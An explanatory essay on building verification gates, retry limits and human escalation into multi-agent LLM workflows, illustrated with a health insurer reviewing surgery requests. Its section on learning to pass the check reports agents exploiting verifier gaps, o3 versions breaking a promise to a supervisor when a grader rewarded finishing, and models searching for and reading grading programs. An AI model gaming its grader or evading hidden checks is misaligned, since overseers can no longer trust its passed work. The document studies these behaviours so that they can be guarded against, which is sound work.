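Checking every step thoroughly would be expensive. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that adding one verifier to a single model call could multiply its cost by up to 53 and its running time by up to 29. More expensive verifiers weren't always better, and some checks lowered accuracy.

The Sherlock paper introduced faults into more than 100 workflows to find out which steps most need checking. It changed a step's instructions, removed some of its context or replaced its output, then measured how much worse the final result became. Faults in the last step did the most damage because no later step could correct them, followed by faults in the first step. Among the middle steps, those that combined several inputs were more vulnerable than the rest. Sherlock therefore prioritizes verifying the last step, then the first, then the middle steps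 with the most inputs. The complete system, which also chooses a suitable verifier for each step, raised accuracy by 18.3% on average over workflows without verification.

In Sherlock, small models from 2024 did the work, on tasks involving mathematics, code and following instructions. Its verifiers also correct the output and pass the correction on, so its results may not carry over to a read-only gate that sends the work back.

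*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) found that a flawed first plan best predicts failure, which is another reason to check early. But the "plan" in that study was already a proposed answer to a multiple-choice question, so unsurprisingly, a wrong one often led to a wrong final answer.

Barrak's figures also suggest that later agents corrected more errors than Reid and colleagues' account implies. The reported repair rates run from about 1% to 10%, but these appear to be shares of all questions, not of the wrong answers. When GPT-4o went first on a set of exam questions, it got 213 of 526 wrong. Only about 84 of the final answers were wrong, so later agents must have corrected at least 129 of those errors, or about 60%. They could do this because each saw the question and could answer it afresh. The insurer's later agents don't repeat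 the coverage lookup, so they are less likely to notice a mistake in it.

Fault experiments like Sherlock's mainly show how much damage an error does once it has happened. The insurer also needs to know how often each step goes wrong. Ignoring the cost of wrongly rejecting good work, a check pays for itself if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the step is wrong, *d* the share of errors the check catches, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. Suppose the coverage lookup is wrong in 2% of cases, a check catches three quarters of these errors, and each one costs $400. The check is then worth up to $6 per case. A program that compares the quoted clause with the plan costs far less than that, so the insurer should add one after the lookup. It can save the slower verifiers for the review, which takes much more interpretation, and for the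 final draft.

Sherlock also reduces waiting by starting the next steps while a verifier is still working, and discards their results if the check leads to a substantially different output. On coding tasks, this cut the average time to a verified result by 49%. If the verifier leaves the output unchanged 80% of the time, the workflow can expect to throw away about 20% of the work it starts early. The insurer could start the risk identification before the check finishes, but not send a letter or pay a deposit, because it can't take those back.

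### The three exits of a gate

After the verifier finishes, the case can leave the gate in one of three ways. If every mandatory condition holds, the case passes, and the orchestrator saves the record of the checks, marks the step as done and starts the next one.

If the verifier finds a fault that the agent could fix, the work goes back to the agent, which needs to know which condition failed and why. For example, "Finding 3 cites page 88, but page 88 lists booked sessions only" is far more useful than "rejected". StateGate adds a list of missing items to the agent's next prompt, and Agent-as-a-Verifier returns the counterexample it found. The stated outcome has to stay the same between attempts. Repeated attempts give a flawed verifier more chances to accept bad work.

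A case goes to the clinician when another attempt wouldn't settle it, such as when records contradict each other, nobody can carry out a check, or a third attempt has failed. The clinician receives the findings, the record of the checks and the open question. Nguyen and Tran require every blocked claim to have a named owner and a next action before it can return to the verifier, so it doesn't sit in a queue that nobody is responsible for.

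If the verifier itself crashes, the case must not pass, but sending it back would make the agent redo a review that may have been good. The orchestrator should run the check again and escalate if it still fails. This is a good reason for the verifier to report "refuted", "unavailable" and "failed" as different results. A plain yes or no would still block the case, but the orchestrator couldn't determine whether to repeat the review, request a missing record or rerun the check.

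## How far can a verifier be trusted?

A verifier can be wrong in two ways. It can pass work that is wrong, which is a false acceptance, or reject work that is right, which is a false rejection. Suppose the insurer's verifier passes 20% of wrong reviews and rejects 5% of right ones. That doesn't mean that 20% of the reviews leaving the gate are wrong, because the share also depends on how often the agent errs. If *e* is the share of the agent's work that is wrong, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then

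share of accepted work that is wrong = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*))

If an agent gets 20% of cases wrong, 1,000 reviews contain 800 correct ones and 200 wrong ones. The verifier passes 760 of the correct reviews and 40 of the wrong ones, so 5% of the accepted reviews are wrong. If the agent got 40% of cases wrong, the same verifier would leave 12.3% of accepted reviews wrong. False rejections also raise this percentage, because they remove correct reviews from the accepted pile. At the original 20% error rate, a verifier that rejected half of the correct reviews would pass 400 correct ones and 40 wrong ones, so 9.1% of accepted reviews would be wrong.

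An organisation therefore needs to know both how often a verifier misses errors and how often it rejects correct work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes a prompt that brought the rate of missed errors close to zero for most models. According to the paper, the verifiers might simply have been calling most proofs incorrect.

### What retries do to the error rate

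The insurer allows three attempts at a review. Suppose the agent is always right on 800 of the 1,000 cases and always wrong on the other 200, however often it tries, and the verifier judges each attempt afresh:

| Attempts allowed | Right reviews accepted | Wrong reviews accepted | Share of accepted reviews that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 40 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 798 | 72 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 800 | 98 | 10.9% |
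| No limit | 800 | 200 | 20.0% |

Almost all correct reviews have passed by the second attempt, so further attempts mostly give incorrect reviews another chance to pass. An incorrect review has a 20% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

This result depends on the agent failing on the same cases every time. If the agent had a 20% chance of error on every attempt at every case, the share would stay at 5% however many attempts the insurer allowed. The result also depends on the verifier's verdicts varying between attempts at the same case. If they didn't, retries would change nothing.

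Real tasks seem closer to the table than to either alternative. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs repeatedly until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much larger hidden set on the programs that passed. For several models, the share of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, which left the hard ones for later attempts. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free.

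Those models started from scratch each time. The insurer's agent gets the reason for each rejection, so it may be able to repair its work. Suppose it repairs half of the wrong reviews that the verifier rejects, without spoiling any right ones. After three attempts, 97% of reviews have passed, and 6.4% of those are wrong. That is much better than 10.9%, but worse than stopping after one attempt. For the second round to be as reliable as the first, the agent would have to repair three quarters of the rejected wrong reviews.

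*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) measured both effects on questions about financial reports. A small model answered, a stronger one scored the answer and gave feedback, and the small model revised its answer over ten rounds. Accuracy rose from 53.6% in the first round to 78.3% in the second and 88.7% in the tenth. On a harder subset, with a passing score of 0.90, 13.5% of the answers that passed in the first round were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that first passed in a later round.

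The second round caused little of this damage. It nearly doubled the number of accepted answers, and Cho and Sun's figures imply that about 15% of the new ones were wrong, so the later rounds must have been considerably worse. A stricter gate also helped. When they required a perfect score, only two of the 238 answers that first passed after round one were wrong, but the gate accepted answers to just 18% of the hard questions in all. This supports a low retry limit for the insurer. The insurer should also record how many attempts each review took, because a pass on the third attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

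### Why agent and verifier make the same mistakes

If the agent counts "attended most sessions" as a completed course of physiotherapy, a verifier that tends to make the same mistake will pass it nearly every time. The arithmetic so far doesn't account for this, because it gives every wrong review the same chance of being caught.

The largest study of such shared errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They used the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% on the second, where it would give 13%. Models from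 the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so random choice is a low baseline for agreement, and people would probably exceed it too. That doesn't help the insurer, which needs the verifier to catch tempting mistakes. The 60% figure covers only cases in which both models are wrong, so it is not a false acceptance rate. Suppose a verifier works out its own answer, passes whatever matches, and would also get half of the agent's failed cases wrong. Its false acceptance rate would then be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

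*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found more overlap in law, where the work, like the insurer's, is largely applying written rules. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, fewer than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

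Panels of judges have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated that nine model judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

### Judges that are too agreeable

Model judges can also lean towards approval. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students, and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hid this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

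A verifier at the insurer that accepted 75% of wrong reviews and rejected 4% of correct ones would be nearly useless. If the agent erred on 20% of cases, about 16% of the accepted reviews would still be wrong.

Newer judges do much better when they check one concrete condition at a time. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 such checks on research reports and coding runs, labelled by human annotators. They scored each judge by averaging its accuracy on satisfied and unsatisfied conditions, so a judge couldn't do well just by marking every condition as satisfied. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7%, compared with 94.5% for human annotators. The best judge of coding runs, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%, compared with 90.5% for human annotators.

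The two studies used different models and tasks, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better models. Peng and colleagues had also removed conditions that were ambiguous or combined several requirements, and an organisation's first draft will probably contain some of each. Even with those conditions removed, judges missed details. In one example, an assistant refused to reveal a password but quoted its secret instructions while refusing, and the judge ruled that it had kept them secret. The insurer's narrow conditions should help, but the verifier still needs testing.

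Judges may also favour their own work. This is difficult to prove because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes, a model may rate its own text higher because the text is better. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using nine sets of problems with known answers and examining the wrong answers alone. Across 37 models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own model family than from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

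Precise criteria don't seem to stop judges from favouring their own outputs. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an analysis of markets for expert services, cites work by Pombal and others in which this bias persisted under fully objective criteria. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

### Learning to pass the check

A verifier's weaknesses matter more once an agent starts adapting to them, which can happen without any intention to cheat. One programming task that Stroebl and colleagues used was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the basic tests contained no decimals. Retrying until a program passes will sometimes select a faulty one like this.

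An agent can use a verifier's feedback to correct a finding or merely to answer the objection. Suppose the verifier rejects a finding because page 88 shows only that physiotherapy sessions were booked. The agent could look for the attendance list and correct the finding if the patient missed most of the sessions. It could also answer the objection by citing another page where a doctor mentions "the completed physiotherapy" in passing, without checking whether the patient attended.

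Training can make this a lasting habit. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether models had learned to follow the grader itself. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and further trained copies of each on invented documents. In some documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in others the reverse. The copies then faced a task they could complete only by using a certain tool, which they had to promise a supervisor not to use.

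The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later versions also sided more with the grader on coding style, though the trend was weaker on some tests. Because these versions had no safety training, the percentages don't show how often a released model would behave this way.

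An agent that follows the grader and one that follows the goal behave identically wherever the grader rewards the right thing, so a long record of passed reviews can't show the insurer which kind it has. The risk grows if the insurer uses the gate's pass rate to train the agent or choose between prompts, because it would then be rewarding errors the verifier misses.

### What the remedies leave open

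Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most when the verifier came from a different model family, and that the benefit shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. It also helped less on factual questions than on mathematics and logic, since checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) is less encouraging. Using probes that read true-or-false judgments from models' internal activations, it found false agreement at 8.9% across families, compared with 9.8% or 8.4% within them, depending on the probe. Both results could hold if a model from another family is less likely to accept familiar-looking reasoning but still makes many of the same false judgments.

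The insurer should therefore choose its verifier by testing it on the agent's actual errors. Lu and colleagues recommend comparing the accuracy of accepted work with the agent's accuracy without a verifier. In the one-attempt example, these are 95% and 80%, a gain of 15 points.

Adding judges brings a smaller improvement. Peng and colleagues found that majority votes helped, with diminishing returns. In Jain and colleagues' study, letting any four of the 14 judges veto an answer raised the share of invalid feedback rejected from 19.2% to 30.9%. Asking the same model several times may add very little, because its votes can be nearly identical. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the votes of repeated Qwen3 judges had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

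**Hidden checks.** An agent can't easily tailor its work to a condition it doesn't know about. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiment, hidden tests exposed errors that the visible tests missed. But every rejection reveals something about the check. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about a hidden test suite. They also report that some versions of o3 often searched for the grading program and read it.

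The insurer should keep its hidden checks where the agent can't access them and send any review that fails a hidden check to a clinician, so that the agent gets no feedback to adapt to. The hidden checks must still follow from the written criteria, or the gate will reject good work for breaking an unstated rule.

**Executable tests.** An executable test has no bias towards its own writing and can't be swayed by a confident explanation, but it can miss any fault it wasn't written to check. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced more programs that passed the basic tests but failed the fuller ones. Even with unlimited retries, some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by a stronger model. Tests also can't settle the insurer's medical judgments.

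**Planted errors.** Ro and colleagues planted faults to find out which steps of a workflow do the most damage. The insurer can plant errors to measure its verifier. It would take reviews that clinicians consider sound, change a detail such as which knee is named, a date or a page number, and count how many changes the verifier misses. The sample has to be fairly large, because a verifier that misses 3% of errors still has about a 5% chance of catching all 100 planted ones.

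The insurer can also test the verifier without an expert by asking it whether page 88 supports the finding and, separately, whether the page fails to support it. If the verifier answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* uses this kind of contradiction to identify errors without labels, but a model whose answers are consistent but wrong passes the test.

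Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. A swapped date contradicts the page, but the agent's own mistakes are often readings that another model would also accept. A better test would plant real errors that clinicians have corrected in old cases.

**Audits of accepted work.** A clinician can redo a random sample of accepted reviews without seeing the verifier's verdict. Of these remedies, only this one directly estimates the share of accepted reviews that are wrong, which is the figure the insurer cares about. If the true share is 5%, an audit of 400 reviews will usually come within about two percentage points of it. The insurer also needs to sample some rejected reviews to estimate either of the verifier's error rates.

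Once it knows those rates, the insurer can use the gate's pass rate to track the agent between audits. Jain and colleagues use this relation, where *g* is the share of the agent's work that is right:

pass rate = *g*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *g*)*a*

In the one-attempt example, a pass rate of 80% gives *g* = 80%. A drop in the pass rate to 74% would mean that the agent's accuracy had fallen to 72%. Using human labels for the feedback of five models, a method built on this relation estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule tested. The method assumes that a verifier's error rates stay the same whichever model did the work. The findings of Kim and Lu and their colleagues give reason to doubt that, so the insurer should repeat the audit whenever it changes either model.

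Auditors make mistakes too. In Peng and colleagues' study, two groups of human annotators working independently agreed on only 90.4% of the conditions, so the insurer needs a second clinician for disputed reviews. An audit also does not check the accepted reviews outside the sample. By the time a clinician finds an error, the patient may already have received the decision.

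## When should the workflow stop and ask a person?

A workflow may need to stop and ask a person when a mistake would do too much damage or is too likely. The damage depends mostly on the action, so the insurer can list the dangerous actions before any case arrives. How likely a mistake is depends on the case, so the workflow has to estimate that during the run.

| Reason to stop | Trigger | Example at the insurer |
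|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Nobody can undo the action | Paying a deposit to the hospital |
| Stakes | A mistake would be very costly | Approving an operation that costs $200,000 |
| Stakes | A law or contract reserves the decision for a person | Refusing treatment on medical grounds |
| Uncertainty | Evidence is missing | The surgeon's office never sends the X-ray |
| Uncertainty | Sources conflict | Two doctors' notes name different knees |
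| Uncertainty | The verifier abstains | It can't tell whether "attended most sessions" meets the criterion |
| Uncertainty | The agent has used up its attempts | The third review fails the gate |
| Uncertainty | The case is unfamiliar | The patient needs an implant that no earlier request involved |

### Why a confident agent should still stop

If the review finds that a patient doesn't meet the criteria, the draft refusal should go to a clinician, even when the cited pages support every finding and the verifier passes all of it. The agent and the verifier may have made the same mistake, and a wrong refusal can leave a patient in pain for months. If a law or contract reserves medical refusals for a clinician, the agent has no authority to refuse, however accurate it is.

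Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) similarly recommends human approval before high-stakes, irreversible and atypical actions in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework counts permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments as irreversible. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), it was the world's first governance framework written specifically for AI agents.

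Read literally, IMDA's list covers everything the insurer sends, since every decision is a communication about healthcare. The insurer could reasonably interpret the list more narrowly. A surgeon has already judged that the patient needs the operation, so a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal directly harms the patient. The insurer therefore sends every refusal to a clinician and considers skipping human review only for routine approvals.

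The framework describes how a software company, Dayos, decided how much human involvement its internal IT requests need. Dayos asked how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, now need only the user's confirmation, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The example shows how to divide the work, but the framework gives no error rates for Dayos, so readers can't judge whether it divided the requests correctly.

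Like the other limits on the agents, these stops belong in the software that runs the tools. At the insurer, the tool that sends decisions should block any refusal that lacks a clinician's approval.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

Researchers have long studied models that may decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for declining. The case may be ambiguous, so the model can't work out the right answer from the information it has, or it may be novel, meaning it differs too much from the model's training data.

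More training doesn't always resolve ambiguity, because the available information may not determine the answer. For example, the surgeon's form didn't say which knee to operate on. Such a case needs a clinician only if the surgeon's office can't provide the answer.

A program can check for novelty before the agent starts, because it only has to compare the new case with earlier ones. Hendrickx and colleagues describe this as a filter in front of the model. The model doesn't have to run on cases the filter rejects, and the reason for the rejection is clear. But such a filter usually can't detect ambiguity, which appears only when the model attempts the case. The insurer therefore needs both a filter before the coverage lookup and the verifier's later checks. The filter should compare the type of operation and the patient's age group with those in cases already tested.

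### When is a doubt worth a clinician's time?

Almost every case leaves some doubt, and clinicians can't review them all. The basic rule is to escalate when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of a review. This is the earlier test of whether a verifier pays for itself, applied to a single case and a reviewer who catches every error.

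The idea comes from pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived an optimal rule for rejecting uncertain cases and showed how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other. Franc, Prusa and Voracek, in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), attribute to Chow a form of the rule in which a system abstains when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining.

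Suppose a clinician's review costs $50 and a wrong approval costs $2,000. The insurer should then escalate any approval with more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong. An approval with a 4% chance of error has an expected loss of $80 and goes to a clinician, while one with a 1% chance has an expected loss of $20 and can be sent without review. If clinicians catch only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to about 3.1% because each review prevents less loss. For an urgent case, *c* also includes the harm of waiting.

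If a wrong refusal causes $50,000 of harm, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The insurer is unlikely to have evidence that fewer than one in a thousand of its agents' refusals are wrong, so the cost rule also supports sending every refusal to a clinician.

Months of pain are hard to price, and Franc and colleagues discuss two alternatives for when costs are hard to compare. An organisation can set a maximum error rate for released work and release as much as that allows. It can also fix the share of work to release, for example because it has a limited number of reviewers, and make the error rate as low as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which releases cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off.

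But the cut-offs can differ a lot. Suppose 900 approvals each have a 2% chance of being wrong and another 100 have a 30% chance. Releasing all of them gives an average error rate of 4.8%, which a 5% limit would allow, even though about 30 of the 100 risky approvals would be wrong. The cost rule would send those 100 to a clinician. An insurer that limits the average error rate therefore still needs separate triggers for cases it knows to be risky.

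All of this assumes that *p* is known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of case.

### Can an agent tell how likely it is to be wrong?

The easiest way to estimate *p* is to ask a model. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. After one agent wrote a patch, another agent built on the same model estimated the chance that it worked. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of the patches worked. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. These models are well behind those in use at the end of 2026.

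The estimates also barely distinguished working patches from faulty ones. A working patch got a higher estimate than a faulty one only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, when chance would give 50%. A drop in confidence during the work was no more informative. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% at the one-quarter point of a run to 17% at the three-quarter point, but it fell slightly more in successful runs than in failed ones.

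When reviewing agents were asked to look for bugs, the share of faulty patches they rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%. With GPT, however, the prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally, so a simple numerical correction would have done better.

Other experiments found similar overconfidence. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks reported 77% confidence on average, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Their confidence was still 65% at the end. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests this happens because agents tend to justify actions they have already chosen. Training can help somewhat. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence that matched its results in text-based environments. The model learned to recognise earlier which tasks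 it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

A confidence score has to do more than match the average success rate. If an agent is right 81% of the time and reports 81% confidence in every answer, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to release. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, published in November, therefore measured how many answers each kind of score could release while keeping the released answers 95% accurate. A small open model, right 81% of the time, answered 10,705 questions. They then repeated the comparison on six datasets that they had not used for training:

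| Source of the score | Share released at 95% accuracy | Share on unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The model states its confidence | 0% | 0% |
| The same model judges the answer in a separate call | 0.5% | 0% |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| A separate classifier (random forest) reads the question and answer | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| A small classifier reads the model's internal state | 62.1% | 20.7% |

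The model's stated confidence was among the best calibrated scores, but no threshold on it made the released answers 90% accurate. It took only eight values and ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 57% of the time. The classifier that used the model's internal state was less well calibrated at first, but a standard rescaling fixed that. This kind of rescaling cannot improve how well a score ranks answers.

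The insurer may not be able to use the best method. The method needs access to the model's internal state, which vendors of closed models don't usually provide, and Alves and Vermeersch trained it on about 75,000 graded answers. They tested only one model, with two billion parameters, and about 98% of the questions in the main test had answers that appear in a given passage. A larger model might judge itself better. Still, the insurer shouldn't use a number such as "95% confident" to open a gate until it has tested that number on its own cases.

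### Building confidence from guidelines

The insurer has something most of these experiments lacked, namely written criteria for what a good decision looks like. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, use such documents to build up a confidence score step by step. They tested their system, GLEAN, on agents that diagnose patients from hospital records:

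1. The system finds medical guidelines that match the agent's final diagnosis.
2. For every step the agent took, a model judges whether the step agrees with a guideline. The system records the probability that the model gives to "yes".
3. The system converts these probabilities to log-odds, which are positive above 50% and negative below it, and adds them up. Later steps count more.
4. A simple statistical model, fitted to 100 runs with known outcomes, turns the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right.
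5. If the result is too uncertain, the system retrieves another guideline. It also checks whether the agent's steps fit the guidelines for competing diagnoses equally well.

If *s*ₜ is the rating of step *t* out of *T* steps, the total is

*S* = Σₜ β^(*T*−*t*) × ln(*s*ₜ / (1 − *s*ₜ))

where β was 0.5 in the experiments. Suppose the patient's history fits the guideline (0.8), the physical examination doesn't (0.3), and the scan does (0.9). The log-odds are 1.39, −0.85 and 2.20, so the total is 0.25 × 1.39 − 0.5 × 0.85 + 2.20 = 2.12. The examination lowers the total, but the scan outweighs it.

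Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on runs that diagnosed three abdominal diseases. Half of the runs had ended in a wrong diagnosis. When they scored each run by the probability that the smaller of two models gave to its own diagnosis being right, 39% of the diagnoses in the top-scoring half were wrong. When they used GLEAN's full method with the same model, that figure fell to 13%.

Much of the score's accuracy came from the text of the guidelines. In a simpler version with one guideline per case, the score ranked a right diagnosis above a wrong one 86% of the time. That fell to 76% with only a short abstract of the guideline and 63% with no guideline text. Three clinicians who reviewed 50 runs rated the tool 4.67 out of 5 for usefulness and said the scores helped them see where to look.

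The insurer could rate each step of a review against its criteria in the same way. It could also check whether the records match the criteria for a cheaper treatment, such as more physiotherapy, as well as they match those for surgery. It would have to fit the statistical model to its own cases, because its agents are presumably wrong less than half the time. Faulty criteria would make the scores misleading. In the earlier example of the fractured knee, a review that applied the physiotherapy rule exactly would get a high score even though the refusal was absurd. An error rate of 13% is far too high to release decisions without human review, so for now such a score is better suited to choosing which cases need extra checks.

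### Testing the rule instead of the score

In Cho and Sun's workflow, a verifier scores an answer and an agent revises it. The workflow releases the first answer that scores at least *s* within *m* rounds, and otherwise gives the task to a person. Cho and Sun don't have to trust the scores, because they measure how often the answers released under each choice of *s* and *m* are wrong, according to human experts. A stricter rule isn't always safer, since a higher threshold or a lower round limit can raise the error rate.

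The procedure runs before deployment:

1. The organisation chooses a maximum error rate α for released answers, and a maximum risk δ of approving a rule that exceeds it. It also lists the thresholds and round limits to test and decides how many expert labels to collect.
2. The software assigns each pilot task one of the thresholds at random, and runs the workflow until an answer passes or the rounds run out.
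3. An expert marks each answer that passed as right or wrong. One label can count for several round limits, because every rule with the same threshold and enough rounds would have released the same answer.
4. For each rule, the software counts the released answers *R* and the wrong ones *B*, and tests whether the true error rate is below α.
5. The software corrects for having tested many rules.
6. Of the approved rules, the organisation uses the one that releases the most. If the software approves none, every task goes to a person.

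The test in the fourth step is an exact binomial test. It calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α:

*P* = Pr(Binomial(*R*, α) ≤ *B*)

Suppose the insurer has a single rule in mind and wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the released answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in 58 answers would be 0.95⁵⁸ = 5.1%, slightly above the 5% that 95% confidence allows. With 59 answers it is 4.8%, so the insurer needs 59 released answers with no errors. If the rule releases a quarter of all cases, collecting them takes about 236 pilot cases.

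A good rule can easily fail this test. Even if only 1.2% of its released answers are wrong, it has about a 51% chance of producing at least one error in 59. A larger sample leaves room for a few errors:

| Labelled answers | Errors allowed | Chance that a rule with a 1.2% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 49% |
| 93 | 1 | 69% |
| 124 | 2 | 81% |
| 181 | 4 | 93% |

The insurer has to choose a row before it sees any labels. If it finds one error in 59 answers and then labels 34 more in the hope of passing the second test, a bad rule gets two chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

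Testing many rules creates the same problem. Three thresholds and ten round limits make 30 rules. If all were unsafe and each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 79% of the time. Cho and Sun therefore divide δ among the rules in advance, giving larger shares to those that allow all ten rounds. The weighted Holm method then tests the rules one at a time, starting with the one that has the strongest evidence relative to its share. When a rule passes, the method divides its share among the remaining rules. Testing stops at the first failure. A ten-round rule starts with a ninth of δ, so at 95% confidence it would need 102 answers without an error to pass on that share alone.

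Cho and Sun prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's true error rate is no higher than α. The proof doesn't require the verifier's scores to be accurate. If the verifier is poor, the method usually sends everything to people.

### What the guarantee cost in practice

In their study of questions about financial reports, Cho and Sun allowed a 5% error rate and a 10% risk of approving a bad rule. They repeated the calibration 30 times and tested each chosen rule on the same 1,000 questions. On average, the workflow answered 2.50% of questions without review with 1,000 labels and 24.17% with 5,000, while the error rate among released answers stayed near 1.20%.

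With 1,000 labels, the method approved a rule in only three of the 30 repetitions, and it was the same rule each time. That rule required a perfect score within ten rounds and released 25% of the test questions. With 5,000 labels, the method chose it in 29 repetitions. The extra labels gave the organisation enough evidence to use a rule that had been safe all along, but they didn't improve the workflow itself. The error rate is less certain than the 30 repetitions might suggest, because it is based on about three wrong answers among the 250 that the rule released. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5%.

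One reason the labels ran into the thousands, when 59 can be enough, is that most went to the looser thresholds, which passed far more answers. Judging by the share of answers each threshold released, at most about one label in eight went to the perfect-score rule. An organisation that commits to one rule beforehand needs far fewer labels, but it may pick the wrong rule.

Cho and Sun also tried rules that relied on the verifier alone and released an answer after three or five high scores in a row. With thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, these rules released 77% to 87% of the answers, but 5.7% to 8.2% of those were wrong. When the rules required perfect scores, they released at most 1.3% of the answers.

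On harder questions, even 800 labels weren't enough to approve any rule at the 5% limit, although the perfect-score rule had an error rate of only 1.48% in the calibration data. At a 10% limit, the method approved that rule in 22 of 30 repetitions. The number of labels needed grows roughly with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the limit and the rule's true error rate. In a simulation, a gap of five percentage points required 600 labels and a gap of one point required 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this growth by running the AI more often, because unlabelled runs don't show whether an expert would accept the answers.

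### What has to stay the same

The guarantee holds only if later tasks come from the same population as the pilot tasks, and if the agent, the verifier and the way they run stay the same. Changing the model version, a prompt or the insurer's criteria breaks these conditions. A change of tasks can lower accuracy. When Alves and Vermeersch kept the threshold fixed, the answers released using their best score were 95% accurate on familiar datasets and 88% accurate on unfamiliar ones.

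The pilot tasks also have to be independent of one another. Fifty nearly identical requests from one hospital provide less evidence about the agent than fifty requests from different hospitals.

The guarantee also assumes the experts' labels are correct. In the financial study, the labels came from the benchmark's answers and a corrected grading program, which the researchers checked with AI assistance. The study therefore didn't test how disagreement among experts would affect the result.

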